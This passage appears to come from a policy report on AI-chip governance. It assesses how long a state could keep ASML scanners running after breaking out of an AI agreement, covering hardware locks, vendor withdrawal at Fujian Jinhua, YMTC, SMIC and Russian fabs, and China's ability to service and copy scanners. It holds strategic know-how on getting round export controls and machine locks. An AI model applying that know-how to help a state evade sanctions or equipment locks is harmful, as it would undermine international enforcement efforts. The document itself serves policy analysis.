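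Mistakes would be more expensive too. Dragon Sector damaged two spare computers and repaired one. Brown and Khan's figures imply that each NXT:1980i costs about $73 million. Its wafer table moves at high speed a fraction of a millimetre below the lens, so a wrong command could wreck parts that China can't replace. Engineers could reduce the risk by working first on computers they had taken out of the scanners, and a state could also accept losses that would ruin a company. Ten scanners might be enough to make a million AI chips a year, so China could destroy 20 of its 270 in failed experiments and still have far more than it needed for that.

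A simple lock added to existing immersion scanners by a software update would probably delay a well-prepared state by weeks or months, and might not delay it at all if its engineers had secretly found a workaround before the breakout. A lock that relied on secure hardware and kept essential data off the machine could last much longer, perhaps years, but none of these cases involved a lock that strong. EUV scanners would probably be harder to unlock, because they are more complex and any one country has fewer of them to experiment on.

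### Keeping an unlocked machine running

Breaking the lock was the last step in SPS's work on the trains. Its mechanics had already overhauled them using a full manual, and the component manufacturers had checked their own parts and returned them. Nobody had cut off the supply of wheels or motors. The Polish case is therefore good evidence about locks, but it doesn't show how long a machine lasts once its vendor and suppliers have all withdrawn.

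The Deere jailbreak also gave Sick Codes the logs that dealers use to diagnose faults. An owner who broke into a scanner's computer might likewise be able to read the machine data that, according to @lithos_graphein, fabs can't see. The owner might then be able to replace a failing sensor before it ruined wafers, but would still have to obtain the new sensor.

Russia's machine tools are the most useful case for studying upkeep because their owners have had to manage without official support. According to StateWatch, the arms manufacturer Kalashnikov reported trouble with supplies, maintenance and servicing in 2022. One importer told IStories that machines with five to ten years of use are no longer precise enough for military work, but he said this to explain why his own customers couldn't be arms makers. Galeev said Russia's stock of machines was holding up because factories could still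 buy parts and consumables.

Some of the help came from people the manufacturer had trained. DMG Mori announced in March 2022 that it was leaving Russia, but Agentstvo found that a company linked to its local manager kept repairing machines at arms plants that year. Agentstvo's *One of the world’s largest machine tool manufacturers might have been supplying* (2024) cites documents suggesting that DMG Mori's Russian factory continued to sell machines until the state took it over in February 2024. DMG Mori denies selling any machines in Russia after the invasion, and StateWatch reports that an internal investigation blamed former employees for selling 122 machines without permission. The factory restarted in 2024 with 40 workers. By its own account, most of the old staff had returned. Steblivskyi and Liemienov report that in May 2026 it exhibited copies of two DMG Mori models, with markings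 for a Russian control system. They also obtained documents showing that companies in the Almaz-Antey group, which makes air defence systems, were developing spare parts for Western machine tools and planned to replace the tools' control systems.

A country with skilled engineers can therefore do much to maintain foreign machines after the vendor leaves. But Russia could buy from dozens of competing manufacturers through countries that hadn't joined the sanctions. RBC-Ukraine, citing Ukrainian intelligence, reported that when tighter sanctions made Western machines harder to get in 2024, Russia bought more Chinese ones with German and Japanese control systems. A state that needed parts for ASML scanners would have far fewer suppliers. It could buy some second-hand machines, and might find other companies able to copy the simpler parts, but only Zeiss makes the lenses. Replacing the control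 system would also be harder, because nobody sells a general-purpose one for scanners.

A lock also reduces the state's total output by less than its length might suggest, because idle scanners wear more slowly. In the earlier example, half of the remaining scanners failed each year, and 270 scanners could make about 39 million AI chips before wearing out. Suppose a lock keeps them all idle for three months. If they age only through use, they still make about 39 million chips, three months later. If they age at the same rate while idle, they make about 33 million. Any larger reduction would have to come from the shortage of parts and expertise after the engineers broke the lock.

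## Chip factories that lost vendor support

Several chip factories have had to manage without the parts and engineers that foreign vendors used to send, mostly because of American export rules or sanctions on Russia. Each is a rough natural experiment, since outsiders can compare the factory's output before and after vendors cut support. Few of these comparisons isolate the effect of losing support, because most vendors withdrew only part of it, other things changed at the same time, and many of the output figures are estimates.

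### Fujian Jinhua

Fujian Jinhua lost vendor support the most abruptly. The state-backed company, on China's south-eastern coast, had built a $6 billion factory for DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers. According to Bloomberg's *The Chipmaker Caught in U.S. Assault on China’s Tech Ambitions* (2018), Jinhua had about 1,000 employees and a pilot line making 5,000 usable wafers a month. It was within months of a deadline to start full production of about 60,000 a month.

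On 30 October 2018 the US government put Jinhua on the Entity List, which cut it off from American exports. According to the US Department of Commerce's *Addition of Fujian Jinhua Integrated Circuit Company, Ltd* (2018), the government acted because the factory was close to completing a large amount of new capacity.

Staff from Applied Materials left on the day of the ban, and KLA-Tencor and Lam Research recalled their engineers too. ASML's engineers had been on the factory floor advising Jinhua on using its scanners. They left within days and abandoned work on a second production line. Many Jinhua employees found out about the departures only afterwards.

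Jinhua also lost the help of United Microelectronics (UMC), the Taiwanese chipmaker that was teaching it to make DRAM. UMC suspended their joint research on 31 October. By January 2019, more than 200 of the roughly 300 engineers it had sent to Jinhua had gone home, according to a Financial Times report reprinted in the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay. Two people close to the companies told the Financial Times that Jinhua was running out of imported materials and would have to stop production by March, about five months after the ban.

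It is hard to know how much of this the toolmakers caused. US prosecutors had charged Jinhua and UMC with stealing trade secrets from the American memory maker Micron, and fear of prosecution seems to have driven away some of the Taiwanese engineers. Materials ran short first, and neither report mentions a scanner breaking down. One person involved in the partnership said that Jinhua had raised its yield further than outsiders realised. The scanners may well have still been working when the factory faced closure.

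If so, a shortage of materials threatened to stop the factory sooner than worn-out scanners would have. Most estimates of how long scanners last without vendor support exceed five months. A state planning a breakout could stockpile materials, but some of them, including the light-sensitive coating for wafers, keep for only months.

Jinhua survived the ban. It now makes 40,000 to 50,000 wafers a month, according to Tom's Hardware's *The state of China's memory industry in 2026* (2026). That is 67 to 83 percent of its original target, and about 90 percent of the wafers go to Huawei. In November 2018, two analysts at Samsung Securities wrote that most market watchers expected Jinhua and another new memory maker, now called CXMT, to be forced out of the market. CXMT has since become the world's fourth-largest DRAM maker.

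Tom's Hardware warns that its capacity figures rest largely on anonymous reporting, and it doesn't report when Jinhua's production recovered or who services its machines. Losing vendor support probably delayed the company by several years. A delay that long would be very useful for an AI agreement, but Jinhua was far easier to stop than a working factory would be.

### YMTC and the rules of October 2022

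In October 2022 the US government barred American companies and citizens from supporting advanced chip production in China without a licence. The rules covered logic chips of the kind used for AI, denser DRAM, and 3D NAND with 128 layers or more. (3D NAND is memory that keeps data when the power is off and stacks its cells in layers.) The rules affected many factories that were already running, including those of Yangtze Memory Technologies (YMTC), a NAND maker in Wuhan.

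KLA and Lam withdrew dozens of support staff from YMTC, according to SupplyChainBrain's *U.S. Suppliers Halt Operations at Top Chinese Memory Chip Maker*. Mezha (2022), citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that suppliers had suspended support for machines already installed at YMTC and temporarily stopped installing new ones. Applied Materials was also pulling people out or preparing to. In December 2022, the US government added YMTC to the Entity List.

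ASML told its American employees to stop serving customers in China, but its other employees could continue to do so. In 2024, Tom's Hardware's *The US wants ASML to stop servicing its advanced chipmaking tools* noted that Dutch, Japanese and Taiwanese specialists could still service machines in advanced Chinese fabs. YMTC therefore lost its American toolmakers but kept its main scanner supplier.

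Some early predictions were bleak. The headline of Tom's Hardware's *Chip Toolmakers Cut Off China's YMTC* ended with "No More 3D NAND". But a source quoted in Transport Topics' *US Chip Suppliers Pull Back From China’s Yangtze Memory* expected YMTC to keep some lines running on stockpiled components.

YMTC did much better than either prediction. Its two factories can together process about 200,000 wafers a month. They have been running at 98 percent of capacity, and YMTC accounted for about 14 percent of the world's NAND shipments in the second quarter of 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's YMTC aims to become the world's largest NAND maker*. Most of the memory it ships has 160 or 232 layers. YMTC has therefore grown in the products the rules were meant to restrict, instead of retreating to simpler ones.

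It is less clear whether YMTC's output fell at first. Nordqvist (2026), in *YMTC parent seeks 33 billion yuan in Shanghai IPO after profit surge*, gives figures from the company's share prospectus, but they start in 2023, after vendors withdrew support. YMTC lost 19.2 billion yuan that year on revenue of 18.7 billion. The export rules may have caused the loss, but the whole memory industry was in a slump at the time, as the Chinese state newspaper Global Times pointed out in *Chinese chipmaker YMTC files for $4.6 billion STAR market IPO*.

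The recovery is also easy to overstate, because memory prices soared. YMTC's revenue in the first quarter of 2026 was three times its average quarterly revenue in 2025. Costs give a better idea of how much it was making, since they don't rise with selling prices. They can be worked out from revenue and gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs):

production cost = revenue × (1 − gross margin)

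| Period | Revenue (billion yuan) | Gross margin | Production cost per quarter (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 18.74 | 5.45% | 4.4 |
| 2025 | 63.18 | 35.3% | 10.2 |
| First quarter of 2026 | 47.04 | 76.77% | 10.9 |

YMTC's production costs rose by only about 7 percent in early 2026, so nearly all of that quarter's jump in revenue came from higher prices. But between 2023 and 2025, its costs more than doubled. Output may not have doubled, because part of the increase was depreciation on new equipment and YMTC may have sold from stock in some years. Still, output very probably rose substantially while American engineers were supposed to be gone.

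Money helped YMTC cope with losing vendor support, and it spent 96 billion yuan (about $14 billion) on factories, equipment and other long-term assets between the start of 2023 and March 2026. The American withdrawal from China was also only partial. Fortune (2025) reported that Lam still earned $1.4 billion there in the last three months of 2024, only 10 percent less than a year before. Much of this presumably came from factories making less advanced chips, so it doesn't show that Lam was helping YMTC.

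YMTC's position was also easier because it makes NAND, which improves mainly by adding layers. That takes better etching and deposition machines, where Chinese toolmakers are strongest, but not necessarily better scanners. More than half the equipment in YMTC's third factory comes from Chinese suppliers, according to Tom's Hardware's *YMTC's third Wuhan fab clears Beijing's 50% local tooling threshold*, but the company still imports its lithography machines. Its success is therefore good evidence that a well-funded factory can survive the loss of American toolmakers, but very little evidence about whether one could survive the loss of ASML.

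CXMT is a slightly better guide, because DRAM makers depend more on lithography. It had a capacity of 40,000 wafers a month in 2020 and produced 720,000 in a quarter by the end of 2025, according to Citrini Research estimates that Maruccia quotes in *Chinese memory maker CXMT's output has grown from 40,000 to 720,000 wafers*. That growth is sixfold, not eighteenfold as the headline implies, because the headline compares a monthly figure with a quarterly one. By November 2026 capacity had reached about 300,000 wafers a month. Some of this growth came before October 2022.

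CXMT also says that its newest manufacturing process uses quadruple patterning, so its factories would probably suffer quickly if ASML stopped maintaining their scanners, which it has not done.

SMIC, the company that matters most for AI chips, lost American support for its advanced fabs at the same time, but still made the 7 nm processor for Huawei's 2023 smartphone.

### The Dutch licences for SMIC's scanners

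American officials wanted ASML's non-American employees to stop servicing advanced scanners in China too. In spring 2024 Alan Estevez, who ran US export policy, went to the Netherlands to ask the government to end this servicing. By August the Dutch government reportedly planned to let some of ASML's licences lapse at the end of the year.

Accounts differed on what would expire. Tom's Hardware reported a ban on servicing, but ChinaTalk's engineer thought that Dutch licences covered only physical goods. If so, the government could let the licences for spare parts expire, but engineers' visits needed no licence. The engineer thought that ASML might stop servicing the scanners anyway, to respect the government's intention, and that Chinese companies would spend the remaining four months stockpiling parts.

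It isn't publicly clear whether all the licences for parts lapsed. But ASML kept the right to do basic maintenance and lost only the right to do major upgrades, a much smaller change than reports in August 2024 had suggested.

Even a complete lapse in vendor support would have affected only the most advanced immersion scanners in China, about 28 machines. According to Tom's Hardware, Wennink told Reuters earlier in 2024 that ASML could install and service everything else it had sold. SMIC allegedly used the restricted models for its improved 7 nm process, so losing them would have hurt the company. But it could probably have moved some of that work to its NXT:1980i machines, since TSMC made its first 7 nm chips without EUV.

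Since then, SMIC has continued to expand and, according to McGuire, to improve its yields. TechInsights' *Top-Tier 300mm Fabs Ramp Up Wafer Capacity in 2025* (2025) named SMIC and Hua Hong as the leaders among Chinese companies adding capacity for 300 mm wafers, the size that advanced fabs use. A lot of that capacity is for ordinary chips, and SMIC doesn't publish its 7 nm output. The best available indication of that output is Huawei's 2026 target for AI dies, which SMIC may not meet.

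ASML stayed, so the episode is most useful as a warning about timing. Months passed between the American request and the planned expiry date, and SMIC could read about both in the news. If governments discussed withdrawing service only after a state left an AI agreement, its fabs would have the same chance to stockpile parts.

### Russia's old scanners

ASML's withdrawal from Russia was more thorough. The company says it has delivered no spare parts for its machines there since the 2022 sanctions. The Dutch newspaper Trouw found from Russian customs records that parts have arrived anyway.

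According to The Moscow Times (2024), small Russian importers obtained parts for ASML machines at least 170 times between February 2022 and December 2023, or about seven times a month. Many of the parts came through intermediaries in China. Several other outlets repeated the story, but all rely on Trouw's investigation. DutchNews' *Russians have Dutch chip making machine for weapons* (2024) refers to 170 parts, which could be a much smaller quantity than 170 imports.

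Nobody has published output figures for these factories before or after the sanctions. DutchNews reports that Russia has at least one old ASML machine, while NL Times' *Russia using old ASML machines to make microchips for weapons* calls the total unclear. Bits&Chips takes the imports as a sign that Russia has at least one working production line, though it concedes there is little direct evidence. The inference seems reasonable, since a factory that keeps buying parts for nearly two years is probably using them, but it could be trying to repair a machine that doesn't run.

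The machines date from the late 1990s and early 2000s and belong to ASML's PAS 5500 series. Depending on the model, they can print features as small as about 90 nm, which is good enough for many military chips but useless for modern AI chips. Parts are unusually easy to find, particularly in China, because ASML still sells refurbished PAS 5500 machines and plans to support them through 2035, according to EMSNow's *Russia bypasses sanctions and obtains spare parts*.

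China would have a harder time than Russia did finding parts, beyond what it could strip from spare or second-hand machines, for an NXT:1980i immersion scanner. Russia's best source was China, which had the same equipment and hadn't joined the sanctions. Most other countries with large numbers of immersion scanners are American allies, which would probably enforce an embargo on China.

### New factories and mature ones

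Jinhua faced closure within months, whereas YMTC grew. One explanation is that Jinhua was new. A chip factory needs every kind of machine in its production line. If a line needs 20 kinds and the vendors leave after installing 19, it can't make any chips. If a finished line loses a tenth of its machines of each kind, it can still make nine-tenths as many chips as before.

A new factory also has more to learn from its vendors, whose engineers install the machines and help tune them until most of the chips work. After some years of operation, a factory's own staff know how each machine behaves and have records of past faults. The factory usually also has spare parts and income from selling chips. Jinhua had little of this. It depended on Taiwanese engineers for experience, and its pilot line was making only 8 percent of the planned output.

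| Case | What vendors withdrew | Output before | Output since | What else affected the result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fujian Jinhua, October 2018 | American and ASML engineers, new machines | 5,000 wafers a month | Expected to stop by March 2019; 40,000 to 50,000 a month in 2026 | Criminal charges, UMC's departure, shortage of materials |
| YMTC, October 2022 | American engineers, parts and new machines | No firm figure for 2022 | About 200,000 wafers a month in 2026 | ASML stayed; memory slump, then boom; Chinese machines |
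| SMIC's restricted scanners, end of 2024 | Upgrades, perhaps some parts | 7 nm output unpublished | 7 nm output unpublished; yields reportedly rising | ASML continued basic maintenance |
| Russian factories, 2022 | All official ASML parts | Unknown | Unknown, but at least one line probably works | Second-hand parts through China |

The cases fit this explanation but don't prove it. Jinhua and YMTC differed in whether ASML stayed as well as in age, and YMTC might have struggled too if ASML had left in 2022. YMTC also had four years to learn from what happened to Jinhua, during which Chinese toolmakers improved.

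SK hynix of South Korea has a working NAND memory factory in the Chinese city of Dalian that can process about 100,000 wafers a month. In 2022 it began building a second factory beside it, but work stopped for about four years while the first factory kept running. Equipment for the second factory may start to arrive in November 2026, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Restarts Dalian Fab 2, Targets 1H27 Mass Production* (2026).

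Asianet Newsable's *SKHY Reportedly Revives China NAND Plant After 4-Year Pause* attributes the delay in Dalian to both the memory slump and American restrictions on equipment. SK hynix might have waited even without the restrictions, and its older factory there doesn't seem to have lost its vendors. The Dalian case therefore supports only the claim that export rules hinder building a factory more than running one.

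The argument that mature factories better withstand losing vendor support rests more on how factories work than on these few examples, but it is still strong. It weakens the threat of service withdrawal, because a breakout would start in declared factories that were already running. Jinhua is the most striking example of what withdrawal can do, but a poor guide to what would happen to SMIC.

However, none of these factories faced a full embargo. No vendor switched off a scanner, and every factory could still get help or parts from someone. In a breakout, ASML, Tokyo Electron, the American toolmakers and the chemical suppliers might all stop their support in the same week. Even a mature factory might then run short of something essential within months, as Jinhua did.

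The effect of losing vendor support would also depend heavily on what the agreement had allowed the factories to make. A fab already making 7 nm phone chips could use the same process for AI chips and would need little more than new masks. A fab that had made only 28 nm chips for years would have experienced staff and working scanners, but it would have to install extra equipment, set up a new process and raise the yield from a low start. Vendors' engineers are most useful during that work, so this fab's position would be closer to Jinhua's. Withdrawing service would therefore be a more serious threat under an agreement that kept declared factories to 28 nm than under one that banned only AI chips.

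## China's record in servicing, upgrading and copying ASML scanners

If ASML withdrew from China, engineers there would have to maintain roughly 300 immersion scanners without its help. People who disagree about whether they could manage often have different tasks in mind. According to IO+'s *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act* (2026), critics of the act warn that Chinese chipmakers, once cut off from maintenance, could take apart, modify and copy the scanners they already own. Sceptics answer that China still can't match the machines ASML was selling in the late 2000s. Both may be right, since engineers might be able to keep existing scanners running for decades without being able to build new ones.

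The argument involves at least four abilities:

- Routine maintenance means cleaning the scanner, changing parts that wear out on schedule and redoing its calibration.
- Module replacement means taking out a failed laser, stage or sensor, fitting another, and bringing the scanner back to its old accuracy. (The stage is the moving platform that carries the wafer.)
- Upgrading means making a scanner more accurate or faster than it was when ASML sold it.
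- Copying means building a new scanner that performs like ASML's.

An owner can have one of these abilities without the others. A fab might upgrade a scanner with a better stage bought second-hand without knowing how to make one. Maintenance, replacement and upgrades require parts as well as skill, so a country with excellent engineers could still run out of lasers.

### Routine maintenance

ASML's own engineers still service scanners in China. Gilli and colleagues put the company's customer-support workforce at roughly 10,000 people, who work twelve-hour shifts, day and night, inside fabs around the world. An engineer trains for nearly a year at centres in Taiwan, the United States and Germany before working on a machine unsupervised. Bloomberg reported in 2024 that some customers share the routine work under joint service contracts, but it's unclear whether any Chinese fab has one.

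Because ASML stayed, there is no published case of a Chinese fab keeping an advanced immersion scanner accurate through several service intervals on its own. But Chinese fabs know a lot about how their scanners behave. An engineer at Naura, a Chinese toolmaker, told Nikkei that chipmakers share the data, formulas and parameters from their leading foreign machines so that local toolmakers can tune their own tools. The fabs must therefore keep detailed records that outsiders can understand. These records probably cover how a fab runs its machines, not the internal machine data that @lithos_graphein says fabs can't see.

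Some of what ASML's engineers know may not be written down. Gilli and colleagues describe one who caught a coming failure by feeling a barely perceptible warp in a cooling hose. If the hose had burst, the machine would have stopped at once. A less experienced engineer would probably have missed the warp, and the fab would have lost some production before the hose was replaced. A state with hundreds of scanners can tolerate such stoppages, unless the failure also wrecks something it can't replace.

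The number of engineers is unlikely to be the obstacle. Suppose one engineer per shift can look after three immersion scanners, and four crews rotate through twelve-hour shifts. A fleet of 270 scanners would then need 360 engineers, and the ten scanners that might be enough to make a million AI chips a year would need 16. A state planning to leave an AI agreement could train that many on its own scanners while ASML's staff were still there to learn from.

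### Replacing and upgrading modules

The best evidence that engineers in China can do more than routine work comes from a Financial Times report that other outlets have relayed. OODA Loop's *China boosts AI chip output by upgrading older ASML machines* carries the report's opening, which says that Chinese plants making advanced smartphone and AI chips have improved the performance of their ASML DUV scanners. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese fabs are reportedly upgrading older ASML DUV lithography chipmaking machines* reports that the work had been going on for about a year at several leading fabs, including SMIC's. The fabs obtained wafer stages, optical elements, sensors and control subsystems on secondary markets. Some came from scanners dismantled outside China, and others from suppliers in legal grey areas.

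Independent engineers, some of them former lithography specialists, reportedly installed and calibrated the parts, not ASML's staff. Export rules bar ASML from improving these scanners' overlay or raising their throughput by more than 1 percent, according to Fudzilla. ASML responded that it obeys the law and doesn't support upgrades beyond what the law permits.

A repost on MEXC identifies the main model as the NXT:1980i, which would make the report directly relevant to a breakout. But the repost also says that model is no longer sold to China, while Brown and Khan count 89 imports of it in 2025, so the repost's details may be unreliable.

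Every version of the report depends on one newspaper's anonymous sources, and none gives the number of scanners upgraded or their overlay before and after. The report seems plausible, because a fab that is short of accurate scanners has a strong reason to try this and a second-hand market exists. It is better evidence of module replacement than of upgrading. Tom's Hardware points out that a new stage can recover accuracy that a scanner has lost through wear. If a scanner's overlay drifted from 2.5 nm to 3 nm and new parts brought it back to 2.5 nm, its owner could truthfully call it improved. And if the better stage came from a newer ASML model, the fab has only moved an ASML part from one machine to another.

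For a breakout, being able to replace parts is more useful than being able to upgrade the scanner. The NXT:1980i is already accurate enough for 7 nm chips, so the state mainly needs to keep it from getting worse.

The report also suggests that either ASML didn't lock the stages and sensors to these individual scanners, or the independent engineers know a way round the lock. Such a lock, much like the one that tied a component to a Polish train, should have stopped outsiders from swapping those parts.

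Asia Times summarises a more pessimistic view of what outsiders can do, from a Chinese columnist who writes as Chengwa. An advanced immersion scanner has two wafer stages, and Chengwa claims that removing one without factory calibration can destroy an alignment that field engineers can't easily restore. Dismantling also lets in particles, disturbs the interferometers (which use light to measure position) and loses the reference points. Chengwa says that fixing this requires software keys and procedures that only the vendor has.

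Chengwa gives no source for this claim, which is hard to reconcile with the report of successful upgrades. They could both be true if the independent engineers had obtained the keys, perhaps from former ASML staff. Permanent keys would keep working after a breakout. But if ASML had to renew the keys, it could block repairs by refusing to do so, even if the scanner itself needed no licence to run.

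The upgrades also weaken the claim by ChinaTalk's engineer that no Chinese company can run these scanners in secret. ASML may have noticed the foreign parts, since its staff still visit the fabs. But the work apparently continued for a year, so if ASML did notice, that didn't stop it.

### The parts China can make

An embargo would shrink the supply of second-hand parts from abroad, so the fabs would depend more on parts China can make. A DUV scanner has about a dozen major component groups, and China lags in two, lenses and light sources, according to TNW's *China’s answer to ASML runs on Zeiss lenses, Financial Times reports*.

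The lens problem is most serious for companies building new scanners. Yuliangsheng, the Shanghai company that co-developed China's first advanced DUV scanner, uses projection lenses from Zeiss, according to two people who spoke to the Financial Times. Zeiss says it sells lithography optics only to ASML. Industry insiders told the newspaper that companies could get the lenses on China's secondary market. Huawei's venture arm has invested in Fujian Zhiqi Photonics, which might eventually make a substitute.

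A scanner already installed in a fab has its lens, which should normally last for years. If Zeiss lenses do circulate second-hand in China, an owner who damaged one might find a replacement, but would be competing with Yuliangsheng for it, because every lens that goes into a new Chinese scanner is one fewer spare for an old ASML machine.

Light sources matter more for upkeep because they wear out. Cymer and Gigaphoton, a Japanese company, dominate the market. Their Chinese competitor, Beijing RSLaser, has supplied lasers for older scanners made by Shanghai Micro Electronics Equipment (SMEE), and Chinese media report that the two companies are developing a laser for a 28 nm machine. Lin Qingyuan, an analyst at the research firm Bernstein, told the Financial Times that building a light source is easy but keeping it stable at high power is difficult.

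A laser that suits a Chinese scanner won't necessarily work in an ASML one, since the laser and scanner have to exchange signals and the lens is designed for light of a very precise wavelength. Refurbishing Cymer's worn laser chambers with new electrodes and windows might be easier, but no public report shows whether RSLaser can do that. If it can't, the fleet depends on stockpiled chambers.

China's progress on stages is harder to judge. PhoneArena's *China needs to double down on its very own ASML project* summarises an article in which a co-founder of SMIC and several other Chinese chip executives claimed progress in EUV lasers, optics and dual-stage platforms. They were calling for a national effort to replace ASML, so they had reason to emphasise both how promising the work was and how much remained to be done. If fabs have been buying second-hand stages from abroad, Chinese-made stages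 are probably either not yet good enough or don't fit the fabs' scanners.

| Part | What China can reportedly make | How much a working scanner needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Laser | Sources for older Chinese scanners; one for 28 nm in development | Chambers wear out, perhaps twice a year at full use |
| Projection lens | No proven equivalent of Zeiss's | Rarely, unless someone damages it |
| Wafer stage | Progress claimed by executives | Occasionally; the surface that holds the wafer wears faster |
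| Alignment sensors | Unclear; fabs reportedly buy them second-hand | Regularly, as they lose accuracy |

### The story of the damaged scanner

In October 2025, a story spread that Chinese engineers had broken an ASML scanner while trying to copy it. If the story were reliable, it would be useful evidence about module replacement, because engineers who can't reassemble a scanner might also fail when changing its parts.

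Asia Times traces the story to a post on X on 19 October by Brandon Weichert, a senior editor at the American magazine The National Interest. Weichert wrote that a DUV scanner in China had broken down, its owners had called ASML for help, and ASML's technicians had found that the Chinese had taken it apart and failed to reassemble it properly. He didn't know whether ASML had repaired it. Asia Times found no other source that could verify any of this.

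Weichert also told the story in his magazine. The passage that Wccftech quotes attributes the account of attempted copying to "a source" and does not name the source or the fab, or give a date. Retellings cite more than one source, with TrendForce's *China Reportedly Damaged DUV Machine in Reverse-Engineering, Called ASML for Help* (2025) referring to "sources" and TechSpot to "local sources". *Chińscy inżynierowie rzekomo uszkodzili maszynę litograficzną ASML DUV podczas próby inżynierii wstecznej*, from the Polish site PurePC, reports that ASML has neither confirmed the story nor commented on it.

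The same Polish article claims that dismantling a DUV scanner without full documentation practically guarantees irreversible damage. It cites no source for this, and the Financial Times report of fabs changing stages and sensors suggests the claim is too strong.

The story is weak evidence either way, and even if Weichert's source was right, the incident would show little about what China can do now. A reader commenting on TechSpot's *Reverse-engineering ASML isn't going great for China* objected that people who take apart unfamiliar machines often break them, and learn from doing so. The owners in the story could also call ASML, whereas after a breakout they would have to try again themselves, on the same machine or another one.

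### Attempts at a copy

The evidence on copying is better, and most of it shows that copying is hard. SMEE, founded more than 20 years ago, has scanners that can make 90 nm chips. One Chinese executive told Nikkei about visiting a fab where an SMEE machine still didn't work properly after a year. Yuliangsheng's immersion scanner is more advanced, and in 2025 the Financial Times compared it with ASML's 2008 designs. But in 2026, UBS analysts placed Chinese lithography about where ASML was in 2004.

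China has begun making immersion scanners in small numbers. JP Morgan Chase analysts quoted in Potkin's *China starts production of home-grown immersion DUV chipmaking tools, source says* cautioned that making a handful isn't the same as making machines that maintain their overlay, yield and reliability over thousands of wafer runs.

China's most ambitious attempt to copy an ASML scanner is a prototype EUV machine in a guarded laboratory in Shenzhen. Reuters' *Inside China's 'Manhattan Project' to rival Western chip power* (2025) relies mainly on two people with knowledge of the project, who said that a team of former ASML engineers completed it in early 2025. The prototype produced EUV light but had not made a working chip. It filled almost an entire factory floor because the team, after failing to match the size of ASML's machine, made theirs many times larger to get more power.

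The government wanted working chips from the prototype by 2028, but people close to the project thought 2030 was more realistic. The prototype's main weakness was its optics, since the researchers had struggled to obtain anything like Zeiss's mirrors. They salvaged other components from older ASML machines or bought them second-hand, sometimes through intermediary companies that hid the real buyer. The prototype also contained restricted parts from Nikon and Canon.

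Reuters' sources thought copying the machine would have been nearly impossible without the former ASML employees. Many were recently retired, Chinese-born engineers, and they worked under false names. A government recruitment drive that began in 2019 offered semiconductor experts signing bonuses starting at $420,000 to $700,000. One recruit was Lin Nan, formerly ASML's head of light source technology. His team in Shanghai filed eight patents on EUV light sources in 18 months.

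By late 2026, no public report had described a working chip made with the prototype. Potkin wrote in July that it was still years from production. In October, Richard Yu, who heads Huawei's consumer business, confirmed that China was developing EUV lithography, according to WinFuture's *Huawei bestätigt die Entwicklung chinesischer EUV-Lithografie* (2026). The Russian article *Китай разрабатывает передовой EUV-литограф* (2026) notes that he didn't say when a machine would be ready. His remark makes the programme's existence more certain but doesn't show how far it has progressed. ASML took almost two decades to get from its first prototype, in 2001, to commercial chips.

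Reuters reports that about 100 recent graduates take apart and reassemble components from both EUV and DUV scanners. A camera films each desk, and anyone who successfully reassembles a component earns a bonus. This work matters more for upkeep than for copying. It gives China people who have handled the insides of DUV scanners, and hours of film showing how the parts fit together. It's less clear that a reassembled part performs as well as before, since that can be tested only in a working scanner.

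### Why owning a scanner isn't enough to copy it

Gilli and colleagues wrote their article in July 2026, after the American accusation that an EUV scanner had reached China. They argue that even if one had, China would gain much less from it than the US government feared.

Their main point is about systems integration, which means making all the parts work together. A laser heats its surroundings, and a fast-moving stage shakes them. Each part therefore has to meet its own target without degrading the others' performance, within tolerances that are often smaller than an atom. A company could build every component correctly and still end up with a scanner that didn't work. Engineers learn to avoid this through years of failed tests and repairs. Much of what they learn is never written down, and no single employee knows all of it. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, told Nikkei that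 most people who worked on the light source don't know how the optics work.

Gilli and colleagues add that owning a scanner doesn't give a country ASML's relationships with its suppliers. ASML develops its EUV parts with about 5,000 other companies and adjusts the specifications until the parts work together. The chemicals and masks also have to suit the machine, so a country that copied the scanner would still have to make its materials work with it. Nor does owning a scanner give a country the ability to maintain it, which takes constant calibration, new parts, software updates and experienced people. As evidence, Gilli and colleagues point out that China hasn't caught up even with immersion scanners from the late 2000s, although it has had ASML's machines to study for many years.

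The difficulty of integrating a scanner's parts is a convincing argument that China would struggle to copy one. It would explain why China can have good lasers, stages and optics in separate laboratories and still lack a competitive scanner. It is much less convincing as an argument that China couldn't keep its existing immersion scanners running, which takes far less than building one.

ASML has already solved the integration problem in every scanner it has sold, so an engineer who fits an identical stage doesn't have to work out how much vibration the lens can tolerate. The engineer can also check the result against the fab's records of the scanner's overlay when it was working properly. Gilli and colleagues are writing about competitive performance at scale, but a breakout state could put up with scanners that were slow, stood idle for days at a time and ruined many wafers.

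A large fleet also makes it easier to repair a scanner without understanding the whole machine. If a scanner's overlay drifts and nobody knows why, engineers can swap its modules one at a time with those of a healthy scanner until the error moves to the other machine. This method is crude and uses up scanner hours. It works much less well for faults caused by interactions between several ageing parts. Those are again integration problems, so the argument of Gilli and colleagues does apply to that part of upkeep.

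Their point about materials also holds despite the reply. Even a fab with perfect scanners needs light-sensitive coatings, which it can't store for long. A small group of Japanese companies supplies most of the advanced coatings used with EUV.

Gilli and colleagues' argument is strongest for EUV scanners that China might seize, for example in Taiwan. EUV scanners need much more upkeep than DUV scanners, China has few or no engineers who have run them in production, and the only machines it could strip for parts would be the ones it captured. Keeping them running without ASML or the local staff would be nearly as hard as Gilli and colleagues suggest.

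### Restarting a disabled scanner

Suppose ASML has disabled an NXT:1980i in a declared Chinese fab, and the state wants to use it to make 7 nm AI chips. The state would have to do four things, none of which involves copying or improving the scanner.

| Task | Ability needed | Evidence that China has it |
|---|---|---|
| Make the locked control software run | Software and electronics skills, outside the four abilities | No public case involving a scanner |
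| Restore any corrections the lock removed | Calibration, as after replacing a module | Anonymous reports of independent engineers doing this; no overlay figures |
| Hold overlay near 2.5 nm for months | Routine maintenance | Likely, but ASML has always been available to help |
| Replace lasers and sensors as they wear out | Module replacement, plus a supply of parts | Skill likely; supply limited by stocks and second-hand machines |

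China's record with hardware therefore gives almost no evidence about whether it could do the first task, breaking the lock. The closest evidence is that the parts fabs bought on secondary markets reportedly included control subsystems. If these were the computers that run the scanner, some engineers in China have already worked on the equipment where a lock would sit. But "control subsystems" could equally mean a circuit board that drives one motor.

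In the short run, China seems fairly well placed to handle the other tasks. Its fabs seem to have access to people who can replace and realign a stage, and they have plenty of scanners to strip for parts. They could probably keep a few dozen scanners printing 7 nm chips for a year or two without ASML, though with worse yields. They are much less likely to be able to keep all 270 NXT:1980i machines in that condition, mostly because of the lasers.

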